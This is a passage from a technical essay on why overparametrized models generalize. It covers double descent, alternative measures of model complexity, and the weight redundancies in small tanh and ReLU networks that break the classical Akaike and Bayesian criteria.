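The guarantee covers the whole class, as in VC theory, but the bound differs from one function to another. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a function with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has a gap of at most 8.3 percentage points. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the images, and each function agrees with only one of them, so a function that fits a typical random labelling has a prior probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less. The bound is then greater than 1 and guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network whose test accuracy is at chance. Researchers have obtained useful guarantees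 for real networks by basing P(h) on the size of the compressed network.

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such large models are simple. Wilson replies that log(1/P(h)) is one, and complains that their 2021 update gives only one sentence to the family of bounds that uses it. Wilson is right on the narrow point, since the Gaussian process shows that the puzzle is not special to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues' own kernel model for MNIST, which fitted every training label exactly and made few test errors, is further evidence of this. But the polynomial's penalty and the Gaussian process's prior explicitly favour simple functions, whereas Inception had no such explicit preference when its regularizers were off. The bound applies to a simple function once training has found it, but doesn't explain why training finds one. Wilson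 offers partial explanations, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards functions that compress well.

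## Test error that falls again as models grow past the data

In linear regression, the classical formula for excess error rises without limit as the parameter count d approaches the number of examples n, and it does not cover larger models. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) kept adding parameters beyond that point and found that the error on new data fell again, typically below the lowest value reached by any model with d < n. They called this pattern double descent.

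### Random waves on handwritten digits

The main example is linear regression on random Fourier features. Each feature multiplies the 784 pixel values of an image by random weights, sums the results and takes the sine or cosine of that sum. This makes each feature a wave in a random direction through the space of images. The random weights stay fixed and training only chooses a coefficient for each feature, so the number of features determines the number of parameters.

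Belkin and colleagues took 10,000 images from MNIST and used least squares to fit ten outputs, one per digit, each a sum of waves with adjustable coefficients. With more than 10,000 waves, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. They chose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution.

With few waves, the test error follows the classical U, falling at first and then rising as the model starts to overfit. It peaks at d = 10,000, where the fit first becomes exact and the classifier has no predictive ability. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar repeated the experiment in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) and needed a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to about 2,000 to plot the squared error. Beyond the peak, the test error falls below the bottom of the U. The limiting model with infinitely many waves, known as a kernel machine,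 predicts better than any finite one. Belkin and colleagues found the same shape with other images, speech recordings and newsgroup posts.

A criterion that penalizes each parameter ranks these models in the wrong order. The models with 10,001 and 60,000 waves both fit the training data perfectly, so Akaike's criterion would rank the smaller one higher, even though it is nearly useless on new data.

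### Why the error explodes when d equals n

The feature matrix has one row per training example and one column per feature. Its singular values measure how far the examples spread out along perpendicular directions in feature space. If the singular value for a direction is s, an error in the labels along that direction changes the coefficients by 1/s times its size. When d is well below n, the examples cover every direction well. As d approaches n, there is almost always some direction in which the examples hardly vary, so s is close to zero there. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) relates the position and shape of the peak to the smallest singular value, and adds that the size of the effect depends on the order in which features enter the model.

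Two examples are enough to reproduce the peak in test error. Suppose the examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the correct label always equals the first feature. The smallest singular value of the feature matrix is about 0.005. If someone records the second label as 1.1 instead of 1, the only exact linear fit has coefficients −9 and 10. For a new example with features (1, 2), that fit predicts 11 instead of 1.

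Adding a third feature, with values of 1 and −1 for the training examples and 0 for the new one, raises the smallest singular value to 1.4. The minimum-norm fit now has coefficients 0.52, 0.53 and −0.05. It still reproduces both labels, including the wrong one, but it predicts 1.57 for the new example. Most of the remaining error comes from the minimum-norm rule, which splits the weight almost equally between two nearly identical features. Even if both labels were correct, the prediction would be 1.50.

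Rylan Schaeffer lists two conditions that a peak requires besides a small singular value: new examples must vary in the poorly covered direction, and even the best model in the class must leave some of the labels unexplained. In the example above, a new input of (1, 1.005) varies little in that direction, so its prediction of 1.05 is almost right. MNIST has few wrong labels, but it meets the second condition because a limited set of waves cannot reproduce the true relation between pixels and digits, and the part they miss acts like noise.

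Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, calculated the whole curve for a simplified problem. The unknown signal is a sum of D waves with random coefficients of equal expected size and a total energy of 1. The learner sees n of D possible measurements, with total noise energy σ², and fits d of the waves, choosing both sets at random. Let ν = n/D and δ = d/D. For large D, the squared error in the coefficients is

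- 1 − 2δ + (1 + σ²) δ(1 − δ)/(ν − δ) when d < n,
- 1 − 2ν + (1 + σ²) ν(1 − ν)/(δ − ν) when d > n.

Both denominators are zero at d = n, so the error is infinite there, even without measurement noise. Without noise, if the learner sees 80% of the measurements, the best model with d < n uses 40% of the waves and has an error of 0.8, while the model with all the waves has an error of 0.2.

Xu and colleagues conclude that smaller models may be preferable when noise is high. Comparing the lowest points of the two branches shows more exactly when this holds. In this problem, the largest model has the lowest test error whenever the noise has less energy than the signal, whatever share of the measurements the learner sees. When the noise has more energy, there is too much of it to learn anything useful, so the smallest model, which fits no waves and predicts zero, is best.

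### A fixed number of fitted dimensions

The minimum-norm solution has d coefficients, but they cannot vary freely. Their vector always lies in the space spanned by the n training examples' feature vectors, since any component perpendicular to that space would increase the norm without changing the fit. Curth and colleagues prove that the solution gives the same predictions as a procedure in two steps:

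- Find the n perpendicular directions in which the training examples' features vary, without looking at the labels.
- Fit the labels by ordinary least squares, using these n directions as the features.

With either 20,000 or 60,000 waves, the second step still fits 10,000 numbers for each digit. The extra waves change only the first step, which builds its 10,000 directions from a richer set of features.

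Belkin and colleagues explain the improvement through smoothness. With more waves, the data can be fitted exactly using smaller coefficients, and the minimum-norm fit approaches the smoothest function that passes through the data. They illustrate this with ten points on a line and random ReLU units as features. The norm of the coefficients, scaled for the number of features, falls from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve looks smoother.

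The second fall therefore depends on choosing the smallest coefficients. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) tests this by fitting random ReLU features to 3,000 MNIST digits and choosing the exact fit whose coefficients were closest to a random point instead of zero. As the random point moved further from zero, performance in the overparametrized range got worse and the curve came closer to the classical prediction. Neither the parameter count nor the training error can account for this difference.

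### The same curve in neural networks

Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of neural networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 MNIST images and ten outputs, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The threshold is ten times the number of images because the squared error compares all ten outputs with their targets. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) traces the peak to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue vanishes at the threshold, much as the smallest singular value does in regression.

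By the same rule, Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need around a billion parameters to fit ImageNet exactly, but Zhang and colleagues' Inception network memorised 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer. The threshold depends on what counts as a fit, because giving the labelled class the highest score is a weaker requirement than matching a thousand output values for every image.

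*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, December 2019) reported the same behaviour in the deep networks of the time. In one experiment, ResNet18 networks of many widths were trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, after 15% of the labels had deliberately been made wrong (*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, 2024). As width increased, test error fell, rose around the width at which the network could barely fit the training set, and fell again. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, reports the effect in networks trained without early stopping or regularization. Label noise makes the effect larger. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), raising the share of wrong labels to 10% and then 20% made the peak in test error higher and moved it to wider networks.

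Nakkiran and colleagues proposed replacing the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They conjectured that making a procedure more complex lowers test error when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, and can raise it when the two are close. Longer training increases the number of examples a network can fit, so a single network's test error can peak and then fall again during training. Adding data can also raise test error, by bringing n closer to the number of examples the network can fit. Nakkiran and colleagues do not specify how far from n is far enough, and Allerbo and Schön object that effective model complexity is often impossible to calculate for overparametrized models.

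Wilson traces double descent to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues, before it had that name. Statisticians could easily miss it because they usually worked with small, fixed sets of features, and because regularization and early stopping flatten the peak. Curth and colleagues add that statisticians often measured error for a fixed design, at the training inputs, where a second fall cannot appear. Every model that fits the data exactly predicts the training labels at those inputs, so its excess error there is σ², the variance of the label noise, however well it predicts elsewhere.

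### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues questioned whether a single horizontal axis makes sense for these experiments. Their clearest case is the decision tree, which sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree. Once the tree could not usefully grow further, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. They plotted total size on one axis, although adding leaves makes a tree more detailed, while adding trees averages out the differences between trees.

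When Curth and colleagues varied one quantity at a time, the second descent disappeared. Adding leaves gave an error curve that was U-shaped or that fell and then levelled off, and adding trees always lowered the error or left it about the same. The peak in the original plot came from joining these two curves at the point where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Boosting, a method that adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, shows a peak for a similar reason, because the experimenters switched from adding rounds of training to averaging more models.

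In regression, the two quantities are the number of directions fitted to the labels and the number of extra waves that only improve those directions. The first equals d until d reaches n, then stays at n while the second grows. Curth and colleagues varied them separately using principal component regression, which fits the labels using only a chosen number of the directions in which the features vary most. The error fell and then rose as they fitted more directions with the number of extra waves fixed, but it fell as they added waves with the number of fitted directions fixed.

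Changing how the model grew moved the peak in test error. When the number of fitted directions stopped at 5,000 and only extra waves were added after that, the error started to fall at 5,000 instead of 10,000. Alternating between adding fitted directions and adding extra waves produced several peaks, some at d > n. Some of the models whose error fell a second time never fitted the training data exactly.

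The argument is strong for trees, because the experimenters decided when to switch. Nobody makes that decision in minimum-norm regression, where anyone who keeps adding waves and solves for the smallest coefficients will see the peak at d = n. The reanalysis explains what changes at that point, but the peak is a real feature of the method. Curth and colleagues also limit their claim to trees, boosting and linear regression, and leave open whether deep networks have similar hidden axes.

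### An effective number of parameters

To replace d, they extend the classical effective number of parameters to new inputs. Trees, boosting and regression all predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. Let sᵢ(x) be the weight of label i in the prediction for input x. For a set of m inputs, they define

effective number of parameters = (n/m) × the sum of sᵢ(x)² over all m inputs and all n labels.

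If each label has independent noise of variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the noise gives the prediction at x a variance of σ² times the sum of sᵢ(x)². The formula therefore measures how much of the label noise reaches the predictions. At the training inputs, it still equals d for ordinary least squares with d < n, and it equals n/k for a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples. With 100 examples, averaging ten neighbours therefore uses ten effective parameters.

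At the training inputs, every exact fit has an effective number of parameters equal to n, because each prediction puts a weight of 1 on its own label and 0 on the rest. The number can be very different at new inputs. In the two-feature example, the weights for the new input are −99 and 100, so the effective number is 2 × (99² + 100²) = 39,602. With the third feature, both weights are about 0.75 and the effective number is 2.2. On MNIST, the effective number also rises sharply up to d = n and then falls. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number, the second descent ran back toward lower values and the curves became U-shaped.

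Allerbo and Schön object that this measure comes close to defining complexity as generalization error, so double descent can never appear. They have a point, because although the formula does not use test labels, it measures variance, which makes up most of the error near the peak. A plot of error against the measure must therefore slope upwards there. The measure can still help choose between models that all fit the training data exactly, since calculating it requires new inputs but no new labels. Curth and colleagues report limited success with this for boosting.

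Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, define a related quantity for any prediction method. It is the number of features at which ordinary regression would have the same gap between training error and error on new inputs. In their example with 100 training examples and up to 300 features, this quantity falls once the model has more than 100 features. The model that predicts best is overparametrized but has the same gap as an ordinary regression with fairly few features. The measure depends on an estimate of prediction error, so it describes how well a model generalizes more than it explains why.

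### Counting the directions that the data determine

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, start from the parameters instead of the predictions. At the end of training, the loss rises steeply when the weights move in some directions and hardly at all in others. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the Hessian measure this curvature. The effective dimensionality is

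the sum over i of λᵢ/(λᵢ + z),

where z is a positive constant that sets how much curvature counts as large. If a network has five parameters, with eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0, and z = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.01 and 0. The effective dimensionality is 2.4. The data have fixed two directions firmly and one partly, and left the other two almost free.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were wide enough to reach a low training loss, their effective dimensionality and test loss both fell as width increased. Among convolutional networks with low training loss, wide, shallow ones had a high effective dimensionality and a high test loss, and added depth lowered both.

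Comparing models by effective dimensionality requires that they have similar training loss, since a network that has learned nothing can also have low effective dimensionality. The measure also depends on how the network is parametrized. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function the same but changes the Hessian. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parametrization.

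Sources disagree about whether effective dimensionality falls during the second descent in linear regression. Wilson shows a linear model in which it does, while Curth and colleagues say that it does not fall once d > n. The algebra supports Curth and colleagues when the existing features and z stay the same, because each new feature can only add to the curvature, so no eigenvalue in the sum gets smaller. Effective dimensionality can fall only if something else changes, such as the features being rescaled as their number grows.

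### Comparing the features

Allerbo and Schön measure complexity without using the fitted coefficients. Their feature-similarity complexity is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. If the vectors always point in the same direction, the model's predictions for different inputs can differ only in scale, and the complexity is 0. If they are always perpendicular, the prediction for one input doesn't restrict the prediction for another, and the complexity is 1. Shrinking the coefficients doesn't change this number, so it describes the model rather than the fitted function.

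The two-example regression shows how far these measures can diverge.

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 2 | 3 |
| Error on the new example | 10 | 0.57 |
| Effective number of parameters at the new example | 39,602 | 2.2 |
| Effective dimensionality, with z = 1 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| Feature-similarity complexity | 0.00002 | 0.89 |

The third feature makes the model more flexible and lets the data determine a second direction, which raises the last two measures. It also stops the fit from amplifying the wrong label, which lowers the effective number of parameters. Whether the larger model is more complex therefore depends on the measure used.

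Allerbo and Schön therefore reach a different conclusion about double descent. With random Fourier features and random forests, feature-similarity complexity rises with model size, and the test error still falls a second time when plotted against this complexity. In neural networks, the features change during training, so Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector. They average the complexity over training, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more. Beyond a certain size, larger networks have lower complexity by this measure, and the second descent disappears. The same happens with boosting.

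A change in starting weights partway through Belkin and colleagues' original network experiment cannot fully explain the second descent. They started each small network from the trained weights of a slightly smaller one, but gave the large networks random starting weights. Allerbo and Schön suspect that this change caused the second descent on MNIST, because the descent begins exactly where the method changed. However, Belkin and colleagues also ran MNIST with random starting weights throughout, and the double descent was noisier but still clear. Allerbo and Schön also found double descent on CIFAR-10 with the same starting method at every size, as long as they plotted the error against the number of hidden units.

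### A polynomial that prefers low orders

Minimum-norm regression treats all coefficients alike, which works well only if the features already favour the right functions. Wilson's polynomial instead penalises high-order terms more heavily. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with this penalty on three regression problems of different complexity, repeating each fit 100 times at several training set sizes. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the others in every case.

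Wilson uses the same idea to criticise a well-known textbook example. The textbook compares polynomials of different degrees by the probability each gives to the data, averaged over its possible coefficients, which is highest for an intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to the assumption that all coefficients are likely to be about the same size. If higher-order coefficients are likely to be smaller, the comparison can favour polynomials of arbitrarily high degree.

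### When more waves make predictions worse

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not mean a larger model always generalizes better. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet give an example from modular arithmetic in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (September 2026). They trained a model to calculate a − b modulo 97, the remainder when a − b is divided by 97, using 3,763 of the 9,409 possible pairs (a, b).

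The features are waves in a and b whose frequencies, r and s, run from −M to M. This gives (2M + 1)² independent functions, which is the relevant parameter count. The model represents each answer as an angle, and the correct rule is the wave with frequencies 1 and −1. Even the smallest model, with M = 1, can therefore represent the correct rule, and increasing M only adds irrelevant waves. Kam and colleagues fitted the coefficients by gradient descent with a fixed penalty on their size.

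| Independent waves | Waves per training example | Best accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,369 | 0.364 | 0.999 |
| 1,849 | 0.491 | 0.992 |
| 2,401 | 0.638 | 0.912 |
| 3,249 | 0.863 | 0.506 |
| 4,225 | 1.123 | 0.185 |
| 6,561 | 1.744 | 0.066 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.010. No second descent appears up to a ratio of 1.744. The decline begins well before the model has as many parameters as examples.

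Over all 9,409 pairs, the waves are uncorrelated, but in a sample of 3,763, each irrelevant wave resembles the correct one slightly by chance. The penalty on squared coefficients is smaller when thousands of these waves share the fit than when the correct one has all the weight, so the solution spreads the weight among them, just as the minimum-norm rule split it between two similar features in the earlier example. On unseen pairs, the irrelevant waves no longer resemble the correct one, and the prediction fails. Longer training would not help, because the solution that minimizes the penalized loss is wrong.

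Below the threshold, the penalty matters as much as the number of waves. With 2,401 waves and a far weaker penalty, Kam and colleagues calculated a solution that classified every unseen pair correctly. Above the threshold, many combinations of waves fit the training pairs exactly, so weakening the penalty no longer guarantees the right answer. In the extreme case, a model with all 9,409 waves, any two different pairs have perpendicular feature vectors. The feature-similarity complexity is therefore 1, and the minimum-norm fit reproduces the training pairs and outputs zero for all others.

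Kam and colleagues also kept the model at 4,225 waves but set all except the 1,089 lowest-frequency waves to zero. Accuracy rose from 0.185 to 1.000, although the nominal parameter count had not changed. Columns of zeros cannot affect a prediction, so this amounts to using the smaller model. The correct wave happened to be among the low frequencies, and the same change would have removed a rule that used high frequencies.

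The experiments cover one rule, one size of training set and one strength of penalty in the gradient-descent runs, and the features never change during training. In the modular task, all waves up to the cutoff count equally, and the penalty does not favour the one that gives the answer. With random Fourier features on MNIST, by contrast, the frequencies follow a bell curve, so adding more of them brings the fit closer to a smooth function, and smoothness suits images of digits.

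## A small network counted by hand: many weight settings, one function

The waves in Kam and colleagues' model are fixed, so different sets of coefficients give different functions once the data includes every pair of numbers. The coefficients are ambiguous only when there are too few examples. In a neural network, many weight settings give the same function on every possible input, so the weights remain ambiguous however much data there is.

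A very small network is enough to show this. It has one input x and one layer of H hidden units. Unit i multiplies x by a weight wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, applies a fixed curve φ and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. The network adds these up:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_H φ(w_H x + b_H).

Each unit has three parameters, so d = 3H, or 300 for H = 100. The curve φ is either the ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

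### Copies that leave the dimension alone

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, only changes the order of the sum. A network with 100 different units therefore has 100! equivalent weight settings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of w, b and a for one tanh unit also leaves the function unchanged. Doing this for any selection of units gives another factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so a typical function of the tanh network has about 10¹⁸⁸ settings.

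That number is huge, but it does little harm to the classical formulas because the copies are isolated points. A small move away from any copy changes the function, so the Fisher information matrix can be invertible there, and the grid argument behind (d/2) log n works around each copy separately. The only loss is that a sender who transmits the weights wastes log₂ 10¹⁸⁸, or about 625 bits, on choosing among equivalent copies. This waste stays the same however many examples there are, while the formula gives about 1,990 bits for 300 parameters at 10,000 examples and more as examples are added.

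### One free scale for every ReLU unit

ReLU units have a continuous symmetry instead of the sign symmetry. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so replacing (w, b, a) with (cw, cb, a/c) leaves the function unchanged. The settings (1, −2, 3), (2, −4, 1.5) and (10, −20, 0.3) all give 3 ReLU(x − 2). Two numbers completely describe the contribution of a unit with positive w: the location of its bend, x = −b/w, and the change in slope there, aw.

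Each unit therefore has a curve of equivalent settings, which removes one of its three dimensions. The 3H parameters act as 2H, so 300 act as 200. The Fisher matrix is singular at every setting because moving a unit's parameters in the direction (w, b, −a) does not change the output to first order.

If this were the only redundancy, the classical formulas would need just a small correction. It accounts for the same H dimensions for every function that uses all its units, so a statistician could fix the scale of each unit and count 2H parameters, much as one drops the Fahrenheit column from a regression that already has Celsius. The correction is tiny in wider networks, removing 512 of about 1.2 million parameters in the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

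### Two units for a one-unit function

The most important redundancy appears when a network has more units than its function needs. Take a tanh network with two units and six parameters, and suppose the function is tanh(x), which needs only one unit. Let the first unit supply at least part of the output, with w₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0. Apart from swaps and sign flips, the solutions form three sets.

| | Conditions | Free to vary | Rank of the Fisher matrix |
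|---|---|---|---|
| Silent unit | a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | w₂ and b₂ | 4 |
| Twin units | w₂ = 1, b₂ = 0, a₁ + a₂ = 1 | a₂, with a₁ adjusting | 3 |
| Unit without input | a₁ = 1, w₂ = b₂ = 0 | a₂ | 5 |

If the second unit has zero output weight, its other two parameters can take any values, which gives a plane of solutions. If the two units have the same input weight and bias, only the sum of their output weights matters, so the solutions form a line that includes 0.3 and 0.7 as well as −4 and 5. The last set is also a line, since a unit with zero input weight and zero bias outputs tanh(0) = 0, so its output weight can take any value.

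In the space of the second unit's three parameters, the silent-unit solutions form the horizontal plane a₂ = 0. The twin-unit line crosses this plane vertically at w₂ = 1, b₂ = 0, and the other line crosses it vertically at w₂ = b₂ = 0. Flipping the second unit's sign gives another vertical line at w₂ = −1, b₂ = 0. At a₂ = 1, the twin-unit line also meets a second plane of solutions, where the first unit is silent and the second alone computes the function.

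The ranks in the table come from the derivatives of the output with respect to the six parameters. In regression with normally distributed noise, each entry of the Fisher matrix is proportional to the product of two of these derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The matrix is singular if some combination of the derivatives is zero for every input. For unit i, the derivatives are

- aᵢ x φ′(wᵢx + bᵢ) with respect to wᵢ,
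- aᵢ φ′(wᵢx + bᵢ) with respect to bᵢ,
- φ(wᵢx + bᵢ) with respect to aᵢ,

where φ′ is the slope of tanh. On the silent-unit plane a₂ = 0, so the derivatives for w₂ and b₂ vanish and the rank falls from six to four. On the twin-unit line, the second unit's derivatives are multiples of the first unit's, which leaves only three independent ones. Where the line crosses the plane, the rank is also three, because the second unit has two zero derivatives and one that duplicates the first unit's.

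The rank on the twin-unit line is lower than you would expect from the size of the solution set. The line has only one dimension, but three of the six directions have no effect to leading order. In two of those three, the units move apart. Suppose each twin has an output weight of ½ and their input weights change to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The changes in output cancel to first order and leave an error proportional to ε². The squared error is then proportional to ε⁴, which is much flatter than the parabola that classical theory assumes.

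At a crossing, no quadratic can approximate the error surface. With w₁ = 1, both biases at zero and a₁ = 1 − a₂, the network's output differs from tanh(x) by about u a₂ x φ′(x) when u = w₂ − 1 is small, so the squared error is proportional to (u a₂)². This is zero when u = 0 or a₂ = 0, so the exact solutions form a cross. The second derivatives are all zero at the centre of the cross, so a criterion based on them cannot detect that the error rises along the diagonals.

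### Simpler functions have more spare settings

The size of the solution set depends on how many units the function needs. If a function needs both tanh units, its settings are eight isolated points, because the units can be ordered in two ways and their signs chosen in four. A function that needs one unit has planes of settings. The zero function needs no units, and setting both output weights to zero leaves the other four parameters free. In general, a function that needs r of the H units has a solution set of dimension 2(H − r), because each unit it doesn't need has two free parameters. With H = 100, the solution set has 198 dimensions for a function that needs one unit, 180 for one that needs ten, and none for one that needs all 100.

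If we round the parameters, we can turn these dimensions into numbers and compare them. Suppose each of the 300 parameters can take 101 values, from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1.

- A typical function that needs all 100 units has about 10¹⁸⁸ settings, all of them swaps and sign flips.
- For tanh(x), there are 100 choices for the working unit, two choices of sign, and 101 values for each of the other 198 free parameters. This gives 200 × 101¹⁹⁸ settings, or about 10³⁹⁹, even without the settings that use twin units.

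The simple function has about 10²¹¹ times as many settings as the complicated one, although the parameter count is 300 for both. A setting drawn at random from the grid is therefore about 10²¹¹ times as likely to give tanh(x) as one particular function that needs all 100 units. But there are far more complicated functions than simple ones, so simple functions are not necessarily common overall.

### When the function determines the weights

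Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, units without a function to perform are the only source of this larger redundancy. Sussmann's networks also have a bias on the output. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the result. A setting is reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

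- a unit has zero output weight,
- a unit has zero input weight, so that it only adds a constant,
- two units have the same input weight and bias,
- two units have the same input weight and bias except for a change of sign in both.

A weight setting is reducible if and only if a smaller network can compute the same function. Two irreducible settings give the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. A minimal tanh network's function therefore determines its weights up to these swaps and sign flips, which produce about 10¹⁸⁸ equivalent settings for 100 units. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended this kind of uniqueness to tanh networks with many layers. They had to exclude special cases, such as one in which the output depends on two weights only through their sum.

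Farrugia-Roberts worked out the complete solution sets for reducible settings, which earlier work had left aside. These sets are connected unions of many flat and curved pieces, like the planes and lines above. In an irreducible network, gradually swapping two units changes the function, but a spare unit makes it possible to swap them while keeping the function the same. While the spare unit's output weight is zero, its input weight and bias can move until they match those of a working unit. The output weight can then shift from the working unit to the matching one, and the working unit becomes the spare. If the function needs at most half of the units, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two of its settings.

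Reducible settings have zero volume in the parameter space, so a tanh network with random weights is irreducible with probability one. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible settings still matter, because learning does not choose settings at random and a setting close to a reducible one behaves almost like it. For example, an output weight of 0.001 leaves the unit's other two parameters almost as free as a weight of zero does, and one cannot distinguish the two cases with a realistic number of noisy examples. The theory is therefore relevant only if trained networks end up close to reducible settings, which Sussmann's theorem does not address.

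### Functional dimension

For ReLU networks, unequal redundancy doesn't depend on rare coincidences. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, introduced a measure of how many independent ways a small change to the parameters can alter the function. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter form a matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have across all such sets. Because of the rescaling symmetry, it is at most the parameter count minus the number of hidden units.

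Their main example has one input, two hidden ReLU units and a ReLU output with its own bias, so it has seven parameters and a functional dimension of at most five. With (w, b, a) set to (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) for the hidden units and an output bias of 1, the function is 1 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and has slope 2 after that. The positions of the two bends, the two nonzero slopes and the height of the flat part describe this function and the nearby ones, so the functional dimension is five.

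If the values are instead (−1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), with an output bias of −1, the network computes ReLU(x − 2). Every nearby setting also gives a single bend followed by a straight line, so the functional dimension is two. The first hidden unit is active only where the output ReLU returns zero, so none of its three parameters has any effect. Both examples depend only on the signs of the seven parameters. If each sign is equally likely and independent of the others, each pattern has probability 1/128.

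Adding parameters may not raise the functional dimension. In a chain of ReLU layers with one unit each, every layer adds a weight and a bias, so 50 layers have 100 parameters. But each ReLU can only flatten parts of the function it receives, so the chain never produces anything more complicated than a ramp between two flat stretches. The positions of the two bends and the heights of the two flat stretches determine such a function, and Grigsby and colleagues prove that the functional dimension never exceeds four, however long the chain is.

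They also show that two settings can give the same function but have different functional dimensions. With hidden units (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1) and an output bias of 1, the seven-parameter network computes ReLU(x + 1). The first unit produces the line to the right of zero and the second produces it to the left, so small parameter changes can alter the two parts separately, and the functional dimension is at least four. With units (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −2, −1) and an output bias of zero, the network computes the same function, but the functional dimension is two. Functional dimension therefore measures the redundancy at a particular setting.

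Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) study how often random ReLU networks have redundancy beyond swaps and rescaling in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. They prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, some weight settings have no such redundancy. They also drew 5,000 random settings for each of several architectures, with as many inputs as units per hidden layer, and estimated each network's functional dimension from a large sample of inputs. With four layers of weights, 25% of the networks of width 5 reached the maximum functional dimension, as did 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%.

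Depth gives parameters more ways to lose their effect. For example, if two units in neighbouring layers are never active for the same input, the weight between them does nothing. The sampled inputs could also have missed a region where some parameter matters, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues left for later work the question of whether training raises or lowers functional dimension.

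### Where the classical criteria break down

Fukumizu warned early on, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, that many statistical methods based on the Fisher information matrix could fail for neural networks because the matrix may be singular. Active learning methods choose which examples to collect next, and Fukumizu's remedy was to remove redundant hidden units during the procedure. The Akaike and Bayesian criteria also need an invertible matrix, but at different steps.

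Akaike's criterion assumes that, close to the true function, the functions a model can fit form a flat d-dimensional space. Fitting then removes dσ² of the squared noise on average. Redundant tanh units can remove far more. Two units with very large input weights act as steps, and with opposite output weights they can form a narrow spike that passes through one measurement without affecting the fit at the others. If the true function is zero, the best spike removes the largest squared noise value in the data. With 1,000 examples, that value is more likely than not to exceed 11σ², whereas the criterion predicts an average of 6σ² for the two units' six parameters. This largest squared value grows roughly as 2σ² log n with the number of examples n, so no fixed penalty per parameter is enough.

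The spike needs very large weights, and ordinary training may never find it. But Akaike's criterion applies to the best-fitting parameters, and here those parameters overfit by more than expected from their number.

Schwarz's derivation of the Bayesian criterion fails in the opposite direction. For a regular model with many examples, almost all of Schwarz's average probability comes from a small region around the best setting. The region's width shrinks as 1/√n in each of the d directions, so its volume shrinks as n^(−d/2), and taking −2 times the logarithm gives the penalty d log n. The exact formula for the volume also divides by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. When the matrix is singular, its determinant is zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume.

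The actual hill is a long ridge that follows the solution set to the edge of the allowed range. For the two-unit network and the function tanh(x), the ridge around the silent-unit plane shrinks in four directions as n grows and keeps its length in the other two. Its volume is proportional to n⁻², so the penalty is at most 4 log n, while the criterion's penalty is 6 log n. With 100 units and the same function, the ridge keeps its length in 198 directions, so the penalty is at most 102 log n instead of 300 log n. For 1,000 examples, that is about 705 instead of 2,072. The crossings can lower the penalty further, and the learning coefficient, which replaces d/2 in the formula, accounts for them.

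If the true function needs all 100 units, its settings are irreducible, the matrix is invertible and 300 log n is the correct penalty. The correct penalty for the same network therefore depends on the function that generated the data, which the researcher does not know when choosing a model. So the researcher cannot delete redundant parameters in advance, the way they could with the temperature columns.

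### How many directions trained networks use

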